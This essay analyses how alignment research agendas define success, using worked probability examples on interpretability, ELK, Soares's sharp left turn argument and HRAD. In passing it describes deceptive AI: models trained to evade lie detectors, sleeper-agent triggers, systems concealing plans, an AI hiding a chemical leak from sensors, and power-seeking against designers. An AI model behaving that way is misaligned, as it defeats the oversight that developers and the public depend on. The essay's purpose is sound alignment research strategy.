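For each breakthrough, Murphy asked how it would affect outer and inner alignment, the cost of training, and the usefulness of the resulting system. He left the probabilities for later work, partly because they are so sensitive to the details of each breakthrough. His approach is very close to the 2022 proposal, since he assumed the research had succeeded and examined only its consequences.

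Several of his breakthroughs can be checked without knowing whether any AGI is aligned. For full understanding, he borrowed three tests from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In one, people who understand how a network works write new weights by hand, without consulting the original, and check whether their copy behaves the same way. The analysis also shows why the exact result matters. A perfect lie detector would not by itself reveal everything an AI system knows, because the system could still refuse to answer.

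Achieving some breakthroughs would also achieve others. Murphy argued that a perfect lie detector would also let people verify that a system cares only about the near future, because such a system would have no long-term reason to keep quiet about its goals. If so, this verification is at least as likely to be achieved as the lie detector, and the lie detector should help at least as much as the verification, unless it has harmful side effects.

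### How the bar changes s and c

More generally, a higher bar for success lowers s and usually raises c. Suppose that an interpretability programme can end in four ways, with the following invented probabilities and effects on the chance that AGI turns out aligned:

| Best result achieved | Probability | Rise in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, but no dependable tool | 0.50 | 0 |
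| Tools that improve monitoring | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Reliable detection of deception | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Complete understanding | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The expected benefit is 0.007 + 0.012 + 0.009, or 0.028. Here is what happens if people set the bar at each level in turn, averaging c over the cases in which the agenda succeeds:

| Success means at least | s | c | s × c | Expected benefit from falling short |
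|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Monitoring tools | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Detection of deception | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Complete understanding | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.028, because the value of the programme doesn't depend on what anyone calls success. But c is more than ten times as large in the last row as in the first. Two researchers who agree on every number in the first table could still seem to disagree badly, if one says success would hardly matter and the other says it would transform our prospects. Someone who sets the bar at complete understanding and ignores partial success will miss about two thirds of the value.

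The best-known attack on interpretability is partly about what would count as success. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained that the agenda's end point was "not clear at all". If the aim is to reverse-engineer a model, he asked, would the result be annotated computer code that does the same thing, or an explanation in ordinary language? If the latter, would it explain each word or each paragraph? He thought it was hopeless to list every feature that a model represents and look for dangerous ones, because a feature is not dangerous in itself. For example, a model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may simply be good at recognising guns.

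Some of Segerie's other objections concern s. In one project, researchers tried to explain a behaviour of a tiny two-layer model, and after refining their hypothesis four times they could account for only 86% of its performance on the measure they used. Others concern c. He thought ordinary prompting was more likely than interpretability to uncover deception, in which case a working interpretability tool would add less than its inventors hoped. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who was considering interpretability work, replied that much of the post amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and that people could do better. His reply is a fair answer to the objections about s, but it doesn't address those about c.

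Segerie's views later moved in this way. In a review of his own post he became more optimistic about feasibility, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can interpret. He now thought listing features might be an end point after all. But he still could not name a reverse-engineering technique that beat conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He also doubted that the features would expose a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, if researchers searched for features using ordinary text without the trigger.

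Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Segerie's question about the end point with an unusually exact success condition for mechanistic interpretability, which starts from a network's small components and builds upwards. If researchers divide the model into parts and pick one at random, they should almost always be able to understand that part well enough to account for 90% of the "optimization" that training has put into it. Roughly, this means that a whole AI system rebuilt from such understanding would work as well as one trained with 90% of the computing power. For a model with a trillion parameters, Greenblatt estimated that the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Researchers would also have to combine the parts into an overall understanding they could use to answer interesting questions. He thought the field was very far from this.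 A celebrated study of how a vision network detects curves explained about half of the performance on the usual measure, which he estimated was probably well under 10% on his own.

Greenblatt set the bar this high because he thought that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. In the first table, he might put something close to zero in the second row. Someone who would put 0.02 there would still disagree with him about c even if they agreed on the probability of each result. But he thought that top-down interpretability methods could be useful without such ambitious success.

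Other researchers rejected the demand for a stated end point. Richard Ngo replied that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Shah described his team's work at Google DeepMind as a bet on creating new abilities that later alignment techniques could use, and said that he didn't usually reason backwards from those uses to today's projects. Nanda later largely agreed with both of them. Ngo's examples show that research can be useful when nobody can say how in advance, but both paid off, so they are weak evidence of how often such research does. If he is right about interpretability, people may have good reason to support it even if they can't state any conditional claim about it. Shah's position leaves more room for such claims, because he also favours testing interpretability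 on practical tasks that researchers will fail at if they don't understand what is going on, such as fixing faults in a model.

Work towards the ambitious aim has since had setbacks. According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models by 2024 or 2025, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for the pragmatic approach instead, with progress measured by empirical feedback on work relevant to safety. In the second table, this is a move up from the bottom row towards "monitoring tools". Success is more likely there and much easier to check, but each success would help less.

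*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical response, argues that the new standard will replace the old one. Looking inside a model takes more resources than methods that don't, and researchers have to compare the results of both. The work that continues is then whatever performs best, whether or not it has produced any understanding. The paper recommends choosing one aim: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

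It is right in principle to compare a tool with methods that take less effort, because a tool that only matches them adds nothing. But today's comparison may be a poor guide to AGI. Asking a model what it is doing may work well now but fail on a system that has learned to conceal its plans, so tools that do worse than such methods today could matter a great deal later.

Another way to lower the bar is to expect less of interpretability on its own. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability tools have too many deep problems to support very confident conclusions, but that they could still add a lot of value as part of a portfolio of safeguards. It allows that they may not make superintelligence any safer. Contributing to such a portfolio is a sensible aim, but an agenda could achieve it on weaker systems without making the 2022 conditional claim true,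 because that claim is about AGI.

### A usable form

Researchers can make success conditions comparable by stating the result, the class of systems it applies to, its reliability, what it requires in resources and lost performance, and its date. Some existing proposals cover much of this. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* assesses each theory of impact by what the tools must let people understand, how cost-effective and reliable they must be, and how they may affect the model's performance. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project described an imaginary agenda to show what it wanted from researchers. In it, training would take as long as usual to within an order of magnitude, and the system's performance would be within 20% of an unaligned system's. The imaginary researchers gave themselves a 5% chance of a viable procedure within 5 years and a 10% chance within 20.

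Here is how the form might look for two agendas. The cost figures for IDA come from that imaginary description, and the other numbers are only illustrative.

| | Interpretability | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A tool that flags statements a model represents internally as false | A training objective on which every best-scoring model tries to do what its overseers want |
| Systems | Language models that match skilled adults at most desk work, including models trained to evade the tool | Models of the same ability, on tasks that no unaided person can judge |
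| Reliability | Catches 99.9% of planted lies, with one false alarm per 1,000 true statements | An outside team searches for a counterexample for a year and finds none |
| Cost | Adds at most 10% to the cost of running the model | Training time of the same order of magnitude, and performance within 20% of an unaligned system |
| Date | A year before developers give such models control of important systems | Before anyone trains an AGI by other means |

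Testers can score a lie detector without knowing whether a model is aligned in general, by training the model to say things they know it has learned are false. They would still have to assume that these planted lies look like spontaneous ones. Murphy similarly worried that researchers would have to develop a lie detector on weak models and hope that stronger models show the same signs when they lie.

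The definition of success has to specify what the reliability figure is a percentage of. Murphy observed that even a 99% accurate lie detector might be too risky to depend on. If developers built 100 misaligned systems, and a detector caught each one independently with probability 0.99, it would miss at least one with probability 0.63. If the systems were copies of a single model, the misses would not be independent, and the detector might miss all of them or none.

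A success condition can depend on the direction of AI development instead of a calendar date. When the project asked for descriptions of real agendas, one researcher described work on aligning AGI that learns in the way the human brain does. He cared more about whether AI development was heading towards such systems than about when they would arrive. His agenda would succeed if he either found a way for programmers to set such a system's motivation reliably or established that no such way exists, which would be a reason to discourage people from building it. If the condition included only the first outcome, the second would count as a failure even though it would be a valuable discovery.

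The class of systems is the hardest part of the form to fill in. If researchers write "today's models", anyone can check the result soon, but estimating c then requires judging how well the result will carry over to AGI. If they write "AGI", the contribution is easier to judge, but nobody can check the success condition until AGI exists, which may be too late. The best compromise is probably to require success on the most capable models available at the stated date, and to explain separately why the result should still hold for AGI.

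## What counts as contributing to alignment

Two researchers who fill in that form for a lie detector could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether the detector would have "meaningfully contributed" to alignment, because people use "contribute" for several relations between a result and a good outcome. People also disagree about what would count as solving the problem.

### Five strengths of "contribute"

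A successful agenda might contribute in any of these ways:

- Sufficient alone: once someone achieves the result, AGI turns out aligned whatever else happens.
- Necessary: AGI cannot turn out aligned unless someone achieves the result.
- A component: the result does a job in at least one complete solution, which would fail without it. There may be other solutions that don't use it.
- Useful at the margin: the result makes a good outcome somewhat more likely, given what everyone else will probably do.
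- Useful only as insight: nobody builds the result into an AI system, but it helps researchers succeed at other agendas.

These labels are a poor guide to the size of c, the amount by which success raises the probability of a good outcome. Suppose a good outcome requires both a lie detector and a way to correct a model that lies, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone will find a way to correct the model. The detector is then necessary, but its c is at most 0.01. A result that is not part of any complete solution could have a c of 0.05 because it prevents some careless mistakes. Success at one agenda can also produce insight that raises another's chance of success. If that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the second agenda has a c of 0.3, the insight adds 0.03 to the first agenda's c.

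Two people can agree that the lie detector would contribute to alignment and mean different things by it. A pessimist may mean that every workable plan needs one. An optimist may mean that AGI will probably turn out fine anyway but a detector would catch a few errors. Once the detector works, the pessimist will want everyone to look for the missing correction, while the optimist will want developers to install the detector and work on other things. The two can also appear to disagree when they don't. If the pessimist says the detector "doesn't solve alignment" and the optimist says it "helps with alignment", each could accept the other's statement.

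In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) thought that no current proposal was good enough on its own but that many offered useful insight. He wouldn't bet on any of them, but he still wanted more work on them. He pointed out that Copernicus's astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. Computational complexity theory has advanced more through studying why its problems are hard than through waiting for clean solutions.

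Counting insight as a contribution in the 2022 proposal's sense raises two difficulties. Almost any competent research produces some insight, so agreement that an agenda would do so is easy to reach and not very informative. Much of what Shimi values also comes from attempts that fail, so it belongs to f, the value of a failed attempt, rather than to c. A researcher can expect to learn a lot from an agenda without having an opinion on what its success would do.

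### What it would be to solve the problem

The target varies as well. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines it using two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task that allows it. He then distinguishes four outcomes:

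- People fail if they lose control.
- They avoid the problem if they stay safe by never building superintelligent AI agents.
- They handle it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can't safely draw on the agents' main beneficial abilities.
- They solve it if they build the agents, can safely draw on those abilities, and achieve both Safety and Benefits.

A result can be enough to solve, handle or avoid the alignment problem without being enough for the other two. A method for confining a superintelligent agent so tightly that it can only do mathematics might be enough to handle the problem, but it would not solve it. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services, none of which pursues its own goals, is an attempt to avoid the problem. Carlsmith thinks that avoiding and handling should both remain options, and that people could get many of the benefits either way.

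Carlsmith also lists standards stricter than his own. "Safety at all scales" requires that people be able to progress safely to the most powerful AI agents anyone could ever build. "Complete alignment" requires AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. A training method might make the first superintelligences reliably helpful but fail on their successors. Such a method could solve the problem on Carlsmith's definition, because people would then have superintelligent help with the next stage. It would be at best one component of safety at all scales, and it might be barely a start on complete alignment, since a helpful system need not share anyone's deepest values.

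Carlsmith's standard is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because one developer could meet it when a rogue AI is already loose or a less careful rival is about to build one. An agenda could therefore "solve alignment" and still have a much lower c than if success guaranteed a good outcome. The 2022 proposal has a lower target in another respect, since it concerns AGI rather than superintelligence. A method that works only on human-level systems might still matter a great deal to Carlsmith, who considers help from such systems a key source of hope.

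### Soares's case against most agendas

A month before ojorgensen's post, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published one of the fullest arguments that most alignment research would do little even if it worked. He built on his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, in which he predicted a "sharp left turn". The argument can be set out as follows:

1. At some point AI systems will start to work very well in domains far beyond those of their training.
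2. Their alignment will not generalise as well as their capabilities, so the good behaviour that developers trained into them will probably break down.
3. A good outcome therefore requires some way to keep a system directed at the intended goal through this change.
4. Most agendas would not provide one, even if researchers achieved their stated goals.
5. So success at most agendas would change little.

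Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and people later used their intelligence to invent birth control. Much of what humans can do accumulated in culture and textbooks, not in genes. He likewise expects AI systems to gain many abilities from sources other than the training that made them behave well.

Most newcomers' research seemed doomed to him for two separate reasons. He thought they were unlikely to reach their goals, which is a doubt about s, and that those goals had little to do with the hard parts of the problem, which is a doubt about c.

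One of the agendas he criticised is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant. It can predict that a certain change will cause a leak and stop the sensors from detecting it. People who see only the predicted sensor readings will approve the change. ARC wants to train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers truthfully when people ask about the leak. But people can check its answers only on questions they can settle themselves. A reporter that gave the answers a human would conclude from the sensors would do equally well on those questions, but it would miss the leak.

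According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI systems to take actions that people like. When a system understands something that people don't, ELK would reveal the information people need to judge an action's consequences.

Soares doubted that this would still work after a sharp left turn. If a system gained its new abilities outside gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that make up training, developers might learn about a fault but have no quick way to train it out. The system might also start to think in concepts the reporter couldn't read. He compared this to someone who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode the visual cortex, but can't follow when one species starts reasoning about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and people would again have to work out how to keep it honest.

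Soares was more positive about John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda. Its central hypothesis is that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, so very different minds will form many of the same ones. For example, a human and an alien who both studied Earth might each arrive at the concept of a tree. If so, researchers who understood the general form of such concepts might be able to find them inside an AGI, and perhaps choose which ones it should pursue. Soares wrote that success, if the hypothesis was right, "would directly solve a big chunk of the problem". He didn't believe the hypothesis in the form the agenda needs, and he didn't expect the agenda to succeed. This is the kind of judgement, with a low s and a high c, that ojorgensen wanted researchers to be able to share.

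Soares wrote that the odds might be favourable if people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each of which would solve the central difficulty if it worked. For illustration, using figures that are not his, if each agenda had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

Soares counted far fewer. In his view, about three approaches that MIRI supported were addressing some part of the difficulty, but the parts were too small and the progress too slow to improve humanity's odds by much. He thought natural abstractions could help if it succeeded wildly, as could sufficiently ambitious interpretability. Current interpretability and the concept extrapolation agenda might make AI slightly safer if other research dealt with the core difficulty. At least nine approaches, including ELK, seemed to him either to assume the key problems away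 or to try to avoid them. His favourable verdict on MIRI's own researchers deserves some suspicion, but he explained it by saying that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he thought would help in this way.

### The replies

Christiano replied in the comments that Soares's central difficulty was too vague to guide research. He suggested finding the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely and working on those, even if no single solution addresses the whole problem. He then listed four ways in which a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training:

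- It might search internally for plans that work well.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, with the ones that are best at gaining influence taking over.
- It might work out how to think better.
- It might deploy new algorithms that bring new risks.

Christiano thought some of these problems were real, but that none ruled out ARC's approach. He argued that a system people had aligned up to that point would itself treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem and try to deal with it. He also thought Soares misunderstood the reporter. ARC intends to update it along with the model at each step of training, so it never has to decode a fully trained alien mind from scratch.

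Wentworth objected that making a vague difficulty concrete may itself be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on what they can already describe may never get to it. Christiano answered that he had nothing against intuitions about deep problems but would expect to see examples supporting them. He argued that existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, so nobody had a collection of otherwise sound proposals that all failed because of a sharp left turn.

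The scarcity of examples is a good reason not to base everyone's research on the sharp left turn. It is weaker evidence that the difficulty isn't real, because we would expect few examples of a problem that appears only in systems nobody has built.

Others disputed what their work was for. A commenter from the ELK project said that ELK was meant as part of a solution to outer alignment, whereas the sharp left turn was roughly an inner alignment problem. The commenter added that even if people solved inner alignment, training on the tasks now available could still produce a dangerous system. Soares had said that a proposal for truthful AI simply missed the problem, and one of its co-authors replied that they had never been trying to solve the hard part. They hoped that institutions for truthful AI would help society deal with alignment, and that the work would attract talented people and produce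 some relevant knowledge. The co-author thus largely conceded that truthful AI would not solve the central difficulty, and claimed only that it would help at the margin and provide some insight.

### Testing the premises

Soares did not argue at length for the first two steps, and in the earlier post he said he was "flatly summarizing" his view. The evolutionary analogy gives them some support, but developers choose what their systems learn from and can correct them along the way, which natural selection could not do. Some commenters also noted that human behaviour has carried over to the modern world fairly well, since people still make friends, tell stories and enjoy food. Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn unlikely, and Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

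Two researchers who disagree only about how AI will develop can reach very different values of c. Suppose an agenda would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 if there is no sharp left turn, and by nothing if there is one. A researcher who puts the probability of a sharp left turn at 20% would calculate c as 0.08, while one who puts it at 95% would calculate 0.005, a sixteenfold difference.

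The third step holds only if someone builds systems that undergo the change. People who avoided building them would not need a solution. Soares agreed that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, but thought the world was nowhere near it.

The fourth step is more open to question. Soares warned that he was answering imaginary versions of most of the researchers, and that he had probably misunderstood their proposals in important ways. His verdicts also depend on what counts as success. He wrote that making an AGI answer questions truthfully and predictably, even after its capabilities had generalised, would be an enormous advance. If success means that, he accepted the conditional claim about truthful AI. He objected that nobody had explained how to achieve it, but that is a doubt about s. Similarly, if success for ELK means a reporter that works on every system, however strange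 its concepts, then his worry that the reporter will stop understanding the system is a doubt about s. His worry that developers couldn't fix the faults it found bears on c instead.

Soares's exchange with Stuart Armstrong about concept extrapolation shows the same difficulty on a small scale. Armstrong's team trained an image classifier on faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word, so the classifier could have learned to recognise either. The team then gave the algorithm unlabelled pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The algorithm was meant to detect that either feature could explain the labels and to produce a candidate goal for each. Armstrong considered this a first step towards AI systems whose goals are updated whenever their understanding of the world changes. Soares thought it a simple,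 worthwhile tool that did little to explain how to make an AGI pursue any chosen concept at all. Neither disputed what the experiment showed. Soares's low estimate of c is reasonable if success means a better classifier, but the agenda addresses his problem directly if success means goals that are updated correctly through any change in understanding.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. By Soares's own account, solving the central difficulty is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. Suppose a good outcome also requires solving one other problem, and the probability of being solved is 0.05 for the central difficulty and 0.20 for the other problem. If these probabilities are independent, a good outcome has a probability of 0.01. Solving the other problem would raise this to 0.05, a c of 0.04. Solving the central difficulty would raise it to 0.20, a c of 0.19.

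On these numbers, work on the central difficulty would help almost five times as much as the other work if it succeeded, but success in the other work would still make a good outcome five times as likely. The other work's c is zero only if the central difficulty is certain to remain unsolved. Soares seems to have accepted something like this, since he endorsed work on a variety of other real problems and complained mainly that so few people were working on the central one. His argument therefore supports moving researchers to the central difficulty more than it supports denying that most agendas would contribute. The exception is an agenda that helps only if there is no sharp left turn, because its value depends on Soares being wrong.

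### Agendas that need each other

Soares's doubts about ELK suggest a pair of agendas that might achieve little separately. ELK might tell developers what is wrong with a system they can't fix, and a method for correcting faults is of limited use to developers who can't find them. Suppose the probability of a good outcome is as follows:

| | Correction method fails | Correction method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
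| ELK fails | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ELK succeeds | 0.32 | 0.70 |

ELK's c is 0.02 if the correction method fails and 0.39 if it succeeds. Its average is about 0.06 for someone who gives the correction method a 10% chance of success, and about 0.21 for someone who gives it a 50% chance. These two people agree on every number in the table but disagree about ELK's contribution, because they disagree about how likely a different agenda, the correction method, is to succeed.

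Assessing such agendas one at a time can also mislead funders. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of success if funded and no chance otherwise. Funding ELK alone raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01, and funding the correction method alone raises it by 0.005. Funding both raises it by 0.1075, about seven times the sum of the separate gains. A funder who judged each proposal alone might reject both.

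One agenda's success can also reduce how much another contributes. Either of two methods might raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.50, with no further increase from using both. Each then has a c of 0.20 if the other fails and zero if the other succeeds. Researchers can deal with both cases by stating what they assume about the rest of the field, or by making one conditional claim about the pair.

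### Results that nobody adopts

A technique that works can't help align an AGI if its developers don't use it. Suppose five developers each build an AGI, and one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Each system independently has a 50% chance of being aligned, or 90% if its developer uses the new technique. If all five use it, the chance that every system is aligned rises from 3% to 59%. If one developer refuses, the chance rises only to 33%, and the technique's c falls from 0.56 to 0.30.

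Developers are more likely to refuse a technique if it takes a lot of extra time and money, which researchers call the "alignment tax". Carlsmith thinks the tax has to be low enough to prevent a loss of control given the competition that actually exists. He doesn't think it has to be so low that careful developers can keep pace with extremely reckless ones. He adds that most developers have their own reasons to avoid a loss of control, so better information about the risks, or sharing safety techniques, might persuade some careless developers to take more care.

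In Soares's account of a conversation with Evan Hubinger, Hubinger hoped to find a training method that produced systems both capable and aligned, and then simply publish it. Nobody would have much reason to make their system misaligned. This would largely remove the problem of getting developers to adopt the method, but Soares replied that the plan made the technical problem no easier and added steps to a solution that nobody had.

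Political work could make technical research contribute more, just as ELK and a correction method each make the other contribute more. Soares thought that an alliance of AI developers would relieve much of the time pressure if its leaders could tell a good plan from a bad one. He reasonably didn't count it as an attempt on the technical problem, but in the five-developer example, persuading the last company would be worth more than a quarter of the whole chance of survival.

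### Results that make AI more dangerous

Finally, a result may help developers build powerful AI sooner. Soares endorsed work on interpretability, but part of him expected people to use it to improve capabilities long before it was good enough for the problems he feared. He thought some other work was capabilities research with "a thin veneer of alignment".

If the harm results from success, it belongs in c. Suppose a complete understanding of neural networks would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 through better safety checks, and lower it by 0.06 because AGI would arrive before other researchers had finished their work. Then c is 0.04. Two people may both say that understanding networks "would help" when only one of them has subtracted the 0.06.

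The value c does not include side effects of the attempt. Rob Bensinger, who helped with Soares's post, worried that calling today's image classifiers "aligned" would give people a false sense of progress on AGI. If c is 0.04, the agenda has a 30% chance of success, and the attempt lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 whether or not it succeeds, then the overall effect is 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.02, or −0.008. Pursuing the agenda would do more harm than good, even though the conditional claim about it would be true.

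## Theories of change as chains of claims that can be checked

A value of c such as 0.04 summarises many judgements about tools, developers and systems that do not exist yet. Two people who disagree about c may not know which of these judgements they disagree on. If they write down the agenda's theory of change, they can replace one broad conditional with several narrower ones and try to agree on each.

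In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, imitating the position people will be in when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on the website of Arb Research's 2025 review, gives the agenda's theory of change as a chain of three steps. First, researchers find techniques that supervise stronger models better than today's training on human feedback does. Next, they track whether the techniques fail as models become more capable. Finally, they keep the stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak supervision and measuring where it breaks.

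Suppose the success condition is a technique that beats current methods on today's models. The rest of the theory becomes roughly these claims:

1. If researchers find such a technique, they will be able to tell how capable a model can become before the technique fails.
2. If they can tell, developers will not rely on the technique beyond that point.
3. If developers respect the limit, the systems they build will be aligned.

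Researchers can at least partly test the first claim on a series of increasingly capable models. The second, which the entry's arrows leave out, is about how companies behave, and someone who knows little about neural networks could have a well-founded opinion on it. The third needs the most argument, because a technique can work as intended and still leave faults it was never meant to correct.

### Multiplying the links

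Suppose a theory of change has five links, and everyone agrees that each will hold with probability 0.8 if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. People can therefore agree that each link will probably hold if the earlier ones do, and still have to conclude that the chain will probably fail. If a complete chain would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.30, and an incomplete one would do nothing, c is 0.33 × 0.30, or about 0.10.

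Small disagreements about individual links also multiply into a large disagreement about the chain. A researcher who puts every link at 0.9 gets 0.59 for the chain, and one who puts every link at 0.7 gets 0.17. They would probably say they have similar views of any single link, but their values of c differ by a factor of 3.5.

The condition "if the earlier ones do" matters because separate estimates don't determine the chance that all five links hold. If people estimate each link at 0.8 without supposing anything about the others, that chance could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the links hold or fail together because they all depend on one fact, such as whether AGI will use concepts that people can read. It is 0 if each link fails in a different fifth of the cases.

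Forgetting the earlier links can also make a bad chain look good. Developers normally install only safety tools that they have tested for years, so it may be true that if they install a lie detector, it will catch a deceptive model. It may also be true that if researchers announced a detector tomorrow, frightened developers would install it at once. But that detector might not catch anything, because developers would have installed it without the usual years of testing.

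An agenda may have more than one route to a good outcome. If two independent chains each have a 0.33 chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 0.55. Anyone who writes down only the most obvious chain will underestimate such an agenda.

### Highly reliable agent designs

For years researchers argued about MIRI's theoretical programme, highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), without agreeing on how it was meant to help. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the programme's question was how to make an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it.

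Standard mathematical models of an agent assume that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and that it and its environment affect each other only through fixed channels of input and output. A real AI system is a program running on a machine inside the world it reasons about. It can't know the trillionth digit of pi without doing the calculation, and something in its environment might alter its memory. MIRI's researchers asked how such a system should reason, with questions such as how confident it should be in a mathematical claim it hasn't proved, and how it should work out what would happen if it took an action that its own program will not in fact take.

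*Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) tries to identify what the dispute over this work is about. It describes three "worlds", each a possible account of the debate. We are in a given world if its argument is what really motivates people at MIRI and its crux is what really divides them from their critics. The post considers only arguments for making HRAD the top technical priority, not the weaker view that it is interesting and adds some value.

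| | What the research must produce | How that would help | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Less confusion about reasoning, perhaps without an exact theory | Developers understand their systems well enough to foresee and fix faults | Whether an imprecise theory can help to align AI |
| World 2 | A theory of rationality precise enough to build an agent from the ground up | People use it to understand agents in general, including those that come from machine learning | Whether such a theory exists, and whether it would help if it did |
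| World 3 | A precise theory that predicts roughly how any given agent will behave | Developers apply it directly to whatever system they have | Whether such a theory exists |

In the second world, people need to understand at least one advanced system, which they can build however they like, while in the third they need to understand every advanced system, including those that other people have built by methods nobody understands.

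"Precise" also has a special meaning here, which Rice took from Rohin Shah's criticisms. A theory is precise if it remains useful when people build two or more further levels on top of it, as they do with physics. An imprecise theory supports one level at most. HRAD was two levels from its target, since its results would have to inform machine learning, which would then produce AGI. Shah thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support two levels. He made an exception for work directly about AGI, such as explaining why people could not necessarily just unplug one, because that work is only one level away.

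David Manheim objected to the definition. He argued that every extra level loses some accuracy, and that good theories differ from bad ones in letting people calculate how much. Behavioural economics describes individuals better than the fiction of the perfectly rational consumer. But economists can't measure how its errors add up across a market, so for many purposes they are better off using the fiction. On this view, the critics should ask how much error a theory of ideal reasoning introduces when people apply it to a neural network.

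Others rejected the second world's argument for different reasons. Paul Christiano seems to have expected good reasoning to be messy in its details, in which case there may be no elegant theory to find. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that a precise theory would help much. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

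The third world had the fewest defenders. Rice mostly doubted that we were in it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, didn't think anyone could get such a theory in the critical period when AGI is new. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a separate mathematical agenda, noted that predicting what arbitrary computer code will do is almost always intractable. But John Wentworth replied that this was his main goal and he expected it to be directly solvable.

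Rice combined all three arguments into one logical formula for the claim that HRAD should come first:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

- A: work on directly aligning machine-learning systems is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: people can use a precise theory of rationality to help align AGI.
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

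Rice pointed out that the order of discussion matters. If two people first settle that A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false, they still can't tell whether the conclusion holds until they settle E. If they start by agreeing that A and B are true, they can stop there, because that is enough to settle the conclusion.

The formula also shows how much of the dispute falls outside the 2022 proposal. A is about rival agendas, so it matters to a ranking but not to whether HRAD would contribute. C and E concern s. Only B and D are about what would follow if the research produced something. E also has an unstated conditional claim behind it, that a theory able to predict any agent would help to align AGI, which few people would deny. Shah's and Christiano's doubts about finding a precise theory are therefore compatible with agreeing that one would help, but Dewey's doubt is not.

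In 2022 Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, gave four arguments for the programme:

- Incidental utility: HRAD produces some value for AI safety, whether or not other research would produce more.
- Deconfusion: people can't align advanced AI without becoming less confused about agency, and HRAD will make them less confused.
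- Precise specification: HRAD will yield a theory precise enough for people to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: HRAD will yield a theory precise enough to analyse any agent.

The last three correspond to Rice's three worlds, and each includes the claim that alignment is impossible without the research. Proponents of deconfusion compared trying to align AI without it to flying a rocket to the Moon without having invented calculus. The paper adds incidental utility, which Rice and Manheim call easier to defend but less interesting, since it doesn't help anyone allocate resources. This is roughly the trade ojorgensen proposed, except that incidental utility is only a claim that the research has some value, while a conditional claim is about what success would do.

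The paper also reports objections to HRAD as a whole. Wei Dai argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems could fail, but he gave the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as a reason for stopping his own work on it. Faster capabilities would be a side effect of the research, so Dai could accept that the research would help if it succeeded and still think that nobody should do it.

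The discussion did establish who was defending which position. Rice and Manheim found no researcher at MIRI who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to them, so part of the earlier criticism was misdirected. Bensinger thought the first two worlds were approximately right. Ngo placed himself in the first, but wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics. He added that he had sometimes realised only after criticising HRAD that his objections didn't address a crux for the people doing it. He had needed to work out their position before rebutting it.

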